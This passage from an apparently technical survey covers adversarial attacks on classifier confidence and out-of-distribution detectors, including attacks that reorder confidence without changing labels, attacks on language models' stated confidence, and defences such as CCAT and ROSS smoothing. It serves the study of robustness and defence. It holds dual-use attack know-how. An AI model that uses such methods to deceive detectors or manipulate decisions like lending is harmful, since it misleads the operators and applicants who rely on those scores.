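The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classifiers presumably can exist. The argument against strong claims also assumes, without proof, that unlimited computation when classifying an image would not by itself make robustness much easier. Tramèr points to evidence that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computation does, and his construction needs no more data than the original detector.

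The factor of two also leaves detection somewhat easier than classification. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One certified CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality used in the proof. It also doesn't apply to unfamiliar images that nobody has altered.

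### Right labels with useless confidence

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. The paper gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the lender to fail could move likely defaulters to the top of the list. Monitoring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, because accuracy stays the same.

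The table shows the effect on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The accuracy determines the best, random and worst values. White-box attackers have the network, while black-box attackers can only query it for labels and must use other networks to compute their changes to the inputs.

| Ranking by confidence | AURC |
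| --- | --- |
| Best possible order | 0.03 |
| MSP, no attack | 0.07 |
| Random order | 0.24 |
| MSP, black-box attack, budget 0.005 | 0.44 |
| MSP, black-box attack, budget 0.05 | 0.46 |
| MSP, white-box attack, budget 0.005 | 0.56 |
| Worst possible order | 0.58 |

The white-box attack made the confidence ranking almost as bad as possible. Under the same attack, nearly all of the 20% most confident answers from EfficientNet, a different image network, were wrong.

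The smallest budgets are less realistic than they look. At a budget of 0.005, the average change used on the ResNet-50 was smaller than one pixel step (1/255, about 0.004), so saving the image could erase much of it. The black-box attack with a budget of 0.05 was just as damaging with an average change of about five pixel steps, so the result doesn't depend on changes smaller than one step.

Other confidence scores were also vulnerable. At a budget of 0.005, a black-box attack raised the AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet-50s from 0.06 to 0.28. This is worse than a random order but better than the 0.44 for a single network. Monte Carlo dropout seemed somewhat more resistant than MSP. A white-box attack raised the error rate of SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to reject, from 0.7% to 8.3% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted.

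The attacker's main obstacle is that the method requires the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to estimate them. An attacker may not need them if the goal is to raise confidence in one label, such as "approve the loan".

Later work has extended such attacks to other aims and systems. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make classifiers overconfident or underconfident without changing their predicted labels. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) also finds that attacks can severely damage calibration, and proposes bounds on the damage. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies similar attacks on networks that classify data arranged as graphs.

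Attackers can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attack on unfamiliar images (notMNIST letters) nearly removed the difference in entropy between them and familiar images, so entropy was no longer useful for deciding which inputs the network should answer. Lowering the network's uncertainty about the letters was still harder than raising its uncertainty about familiar images.

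Models that answer questions have similar weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacked the confidence that language models state in words. Confidence moved about as far when the attack was not allowed to change the answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) held the answers of vision-language models fixed and attacked several measures of their confidence, including output probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, and the stability of the answer under internal changes.

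The attacker may be the system's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that someone who controls a network's parameters can set its confidence as they like in a chosen region of inputs without changing its other outputs. A lender could use this to turn away a group of applicants on the grounds that the model is "uncertain" about them, even though it labels them correctly.

### Changing the label and the attributions together

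A NeurIPS reviewer warned that an attacker who knows about ABC's attributions might produce adversarial inputs with high confidence. A small linear network shows that this is possible in principle. The network chooses the first class when a + b + c − 1.5 is positive. The input (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores −0.1, so the network assigns it to the second class. An attacker who adds 0.4 to each feature raises the score to 1.1 and changes the label to the first class.

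Resetting any one of the three features to zero now leaves the score at 0.2 or more, so ABC is 1, as it was before the attack. The attributions also have nearly the same pattern as before, because the attacker changed all the features equally. In a linear network, ABC chooses features in proportion to their weights, so changing the input cannot make it choose the altered features more often.

Real networks aren't linear, and the example doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed on photographs. But real networks can also mislabel an image without a visible shift in attributions. DeepFool wasn't designed to preserve heat maps, yet it left many of Lorenz and colleagues' maps almost unchanged, and an attack designed to preserve them could presumably do better. A convincing test of ABC would therefore have to use an attack that penalises low ABC, and report how many images are mislabelled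 and still pass the detector.

### The cost to the attacker

Defenders can reply that fooling two systems is harder than fooling one. The best evidence for this in the 2017 study is the dropout result. Evading dropout on CIFAR-10 required changing images about five times as much as usual, by an average L2 distance of 1.1. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each color value by about 5 out of 255, which Carlini and Wagner still found imperceptible. On MNIST, the changes needed to evade dropout and the density score were nearly visible.

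Evading a detector can also lower an attack's success rate. In Kalita and Singh's 2026 attack on their own consistency score, a heavy penalty on instability left few wrong labels. Any such protection has to be measured against the best attack that researchers can find. Roth's test provided none against the attack that reduced its detection rate to 0%, which still fooled the classifier every time within the original budget.

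Many operators worry more about accidents than attackers. A wildlife camera has to cope with fog and unknown species, and neither adapts to the detector. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing every out-of-distribution detector on strong standard attacks, but they place adaptive attacks last in their proposed sequence of tests and don't consider resistance to them the ultimate goal. That priority is reasonable for the camera but poor for the lender, whose applicants have a reason to learn how the model ranks them.

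## Training and smoothing to make confidence hold under attack

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right class a high probability on unaltered images, but the loss doesn't limit its confidence on attacked versions of them. On one view, this is why confidence scores become unreliable under attack, and the remedy is to change the training instead of adding a detector to a trained network.

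The standard method is adversarial training, in which PGD alters the training images within a size limit at each step and the network learns to give the altered images their true labels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that the network should not be trained to be highly confident all the way to that limit, because it learns nothing about larger changes. An attacker who slightly exceeds the limit, or measures the change by a different norm, can often find a confident mistake.

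### Confidence that falls as the change grows

Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original. It works as follows:

1. For half the images in each batch, find the change δ within the budget ε that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
2. Replace the true label with a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all K classes. The larger the change, the closer the mixture is to equal probabilities.
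3. Train on these images and targets, and on the other half of the batch with no changes and the usual labels.

The target for the altered images is

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target flatten quickly as the change to the image grows. With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, so the target is 0.41 for the true class and 0.065 for each of the others. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 0.10 for every class. The training is meant to keep the network unsure beyond the budget too, so that a confidence threshold rejects attacks the network never trained on. The method resembles outlier exposure, but uses attacked images instead of unfamiliar ones.

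CCAT should also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Suppose two training points from different classes lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training trains the network to give both labels at both points, so at best the network gets the rarer one wrong. CCAT trains it only to give equal class probabilities at distance ε from each point, so the network can still label both points correctly.

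### Results at a fixed acceptance rate

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 99% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. They then calculate a robust error:

robust error = (images with an accepted, mislabelled version) / (images with any accepted version)

An image's versions include every change the attacker may make to it. If 990 of 1,000 test images have at least one accepted version, and the attacker can turn 198 of those 990 into accepted mistakes, the error is 198/990, or 20%.

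The evaluation used seven attacks, most of which maximise confidence in a wrong class, with up to 50 random starts and 5,000 steps. An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds. The table gives robust errors for networks trained only on L∞ changes of up to 0.03, or about 8/255. L1 is the sum of all the changes to an image. A frame attack may repaint a border three pixels wide.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
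| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| L1, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| Frame | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training against most of the unseen attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse against the attack used in training and nearly useless when that attack's perturbation budget was doubled. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error of 43.5% against the CIFAR-10 attack at a budget of 0.03, though it used a network about ten times as large. The Mahalanobis detector had an error of 94.1% against the same attack, even though none of the attacks was designed against its distance score.

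CCAT also rejected every image that an attacker had made by optimising random noise for high confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 83% of such images.

On CIFAR-10, CCAT raised clean error only slightly, from 8.3% with ordinary training to 10.1%, while adversarial training raised it to 16.6%. Among accepted images, the error was 6.7% with CCAT and 7.4% with ordinary training. However, CCAT training requires a lot of computation because every batch needs a 40-step attack on half its images.

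### A stronger attack on CCAT

On SVHN, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6% against CCAT and the next best only 13.7%, but all the runs combined produced 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the best run alone produced 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But if different runs keep finding different failures, a better search will probably find more.

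*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows how a network's confidence can mislead an attacker's search for inputs that fool it. In tests on film reviews, making a text classifier extremely confident or extremely unsure raised its measured accuracy under attack. Some of these classifiers differed from the original only in temperature, so any altered review that fooled the original would fool them too. Their measured accuracy rose only because the attacks failed to find those reviews. CCAT's nearly flat outputs could hinder an attacker in a similar way.

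*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) attacked CCAT again with a method that also searches for high-confidence mistakes but tries several step sizes. The table compares this attack with Stutz and colleagues' PGD attack by robustness with detection, where higher is better for the defender.

| Dataset | Seen attacks, original PGD | Seen attacks, stronger attack | Unseen attacks, original PGD | Unseen attacks, stronger attack |
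| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

CCAT kept most of its protection on MNIST. On the two colour datasets, it kept part of its robustness to the kind of attack used in training but lost nearly all of its robustness to the unseen attacks in this test. Robustness to unseen attacks had been its main selling point. The clean-accuracy results still stand because they don't depend on the strength of the attacks.

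*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) also objects that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class during training, but the detector uses the highest probability at test time because the true class is unknown. When the predicted label is wrong, the highest probability belongs to another class and may not be calibrated. The paper proposes training a second output to estimate the true class's probability and using it together with the ordinary confidence.

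### Whether adversarial training reduces overconfidence

Adversarial training might improve confidence scores even without CCAT's special targets. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. They used models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, in a few cases, ImageNet. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong answers.

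The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. Their calibration error on CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 0.19 versus 0.67 on clean images and 0.27 versus 0.68 under PGD. The 0.67 can't be the usual ECE, because a confident network that is right on 92% of images can overstate its accuracy by at most eight percentage points on average. Grabinski and colleagues define the error with an adjustable exponent that can give the largest gaps more weight, which may explain the high values. Their figures can be compared with each other but not with ECEs from other papers.

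Lower confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily make them easier to find, because confidence in right answers may fall as well. On clean CIFAR images, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Under PGD attack, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks' confidence still helped tell them apart.

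Adversarially trained networks lost nearly all their advantage in detecting mistakes under Squares, an attack that tries random changes without using gradients. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to gradient-based attacks. A simpler reason may be that Squares, like DeepFool, stops as soon as the label changes, so even an ordinary network may have low confidence in the result.

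Unlike the previous two attacks, Stutz and colleagues' attacks were designed to defeat the confidence score by maximising confidence in wrong labels. Without exceeding the budget used in training, they turned 47.6% of the images that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had labelled correctly into mistakes confident enough to be accepted. That network was smaller than many on the leaderboard, so the best models might do better. But lower average overconfidence is not enough to stop an attacker who aims for high confidence.

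### The price on unfamiliar images

Adversarial training can also weaken the detection of unaltered but unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50 that differed mainly in how they were trained. The table shows the effect of adversarial training with larger L∞ budgets. AUROC is averaged over all the detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images.

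| Training budget | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.9% | 0.035 | 0.889 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.012 | 0.873 |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.048 | 0.834 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.089 | 0.803 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.133 | 0.706 |

Mild adversarial training improved calibration, but strong adversarial training made it worse than it was with none. A likely reason is that the networks became underconfident, since Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the logit margins. Detection of unfamiliar images got worse with each increase in training strength.

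Lower accuracy explains part of the loss for MSP. Across the 56 models, MSP separated correctly labelled familiar images from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.907, but for mislabelled familiar images the AUROC was only 0.677. If those two figures stayed fixed, a fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 54.6% would lower the overall AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.80. Detectors that use richer features depend less on whether the label is right. GRAM, which compares patterns of activity across many layers, scored 0.897 on both groups.

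Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better detection either. Among networks more accurate than the original, which scored 76.2%, average AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised accuracy to 78.6% but had an average AUROC of only 0.797. About 21% of the variation in AUROC came from how well the detector suited the training method, so an operator who retrains a network should test its detector again.

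### Adversarial training with a distance score

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use adversarial training and train the network to group its classes on two curved surfaces. Their optimiser steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. They score an image by the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest training image, rather than by softmax confidence.

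On CIFAR-10, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.948 across clean images and five attacks with a budget of 8/255. Under PGD it scored 0.947, compared with 0.720 for a version without adversarial training or the special optimiser. Under AutoAttack, a strong combination of standard attacks, it scored 0.930, though it accepted 32% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. Training took 500 passes through the data, with new attacks throughout.

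The choice of training attack had a large effect. Li, Chang and Chen trained on Jitter, an attack that adds noise to its own objective and favours smaller changes once the model misclassifies the image. When they replaced Jitter with PGD, the AUROC on *clean* images fell from 0.958 to 0.603.

Stutz and colleagues want the detector to reject an attacked image if the classifier mislabels it. Li, Chang and Chen also differ from them here, because they want the detector to accept an attacked photograph of a known class as familiar, so an attacked cat can count as a success even if the classifier calls it a dog. They report only standard attacks on the classifier, so the results don't show how well the distance score would work against an attacker who optimised against it directly.

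### Smoothing the score instead of retraining

Retraining isn't an option for an operator who receives a finished network. In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed a method called ROSS that can be added to almost any existing score. The detector makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and computes the original score for every copy. It then takes the median, m, which a few extreme values can't move far. It also computes the median distance of the scores from m, written d here, as a measure of instability. The final score is

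ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05 / d)

The threshold t is set so that 95% of familiar validation images score above it. Only stable scores above t receive a bonus, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are stable but low.

For example, suppose t is 0.60 and two images both have a median of 0.84. If d is 0.02 for the first image and 0.14 for the second, their ROSS scores are 0.60 + 0.24 × 3.5 = 1.44 and 0.93, respectively.

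Stoica and colleagues tested PGD attacks that lower the scores of familiar images to cause false alarms, and others that raise the scores of unfamiliar images to get them accepted. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for GEN, a score related to entropy, with and without ROSS.

| Budget | GEN, familiar lowered | With ROSS | GEN, unfamiliar raised | With ROSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
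| 4/255 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 8/255 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

ROSS prevents the complete reversal seen with GEN alone and does about equally well in both directions. At 8/255, however, it is only slightly better than guessing, and at the 95% threshold it accepts about 88% of the unfamiliar images.

The amount of noise determines how much clean performance the operator gives up. The next table covers the attack that raises the scores of unfamiliar images.

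| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 (the main setting) | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

With the most noise, the attack changes little because the score was already poor. On a graphics processor that can handle all the copies at once, the time per image rises only modestly, from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. But the detector still does 25 times as many passes through the network, which would matter on a smaller device.

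The stability bonus helps less than one would expect from the method's design. On clean CIFAR-10 tests it raised the AUROC from 0.837 for the median alone to 0.847, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it made almost no difference. Instability alone had AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.38 on those two datasets, so unfamiliar images there usually had *more* stable scores than familiar ones.

The attacks in the main tests targeted GEN, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS itself that averaged over five noisy copies, with a budget of 4/255. It left the AUROC about three points higher than ordinary PGD did. They argue that ROSS resists gradient-based attacks partly because it computes no gradients, but their PGD results show that an attacker can still compute gradients through the original score.

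Surviving an attack that averages over noise is weak evidence that a detector is secure. Roth and colleagues' test also held up fairly well against such an attack, but it failed when attackers imitated the logits of ordinary images. The corresponding attack on ROSS would give an unfamiliar image the median and stability of a familiar one, and Stoica and colleagues don't report trying it.
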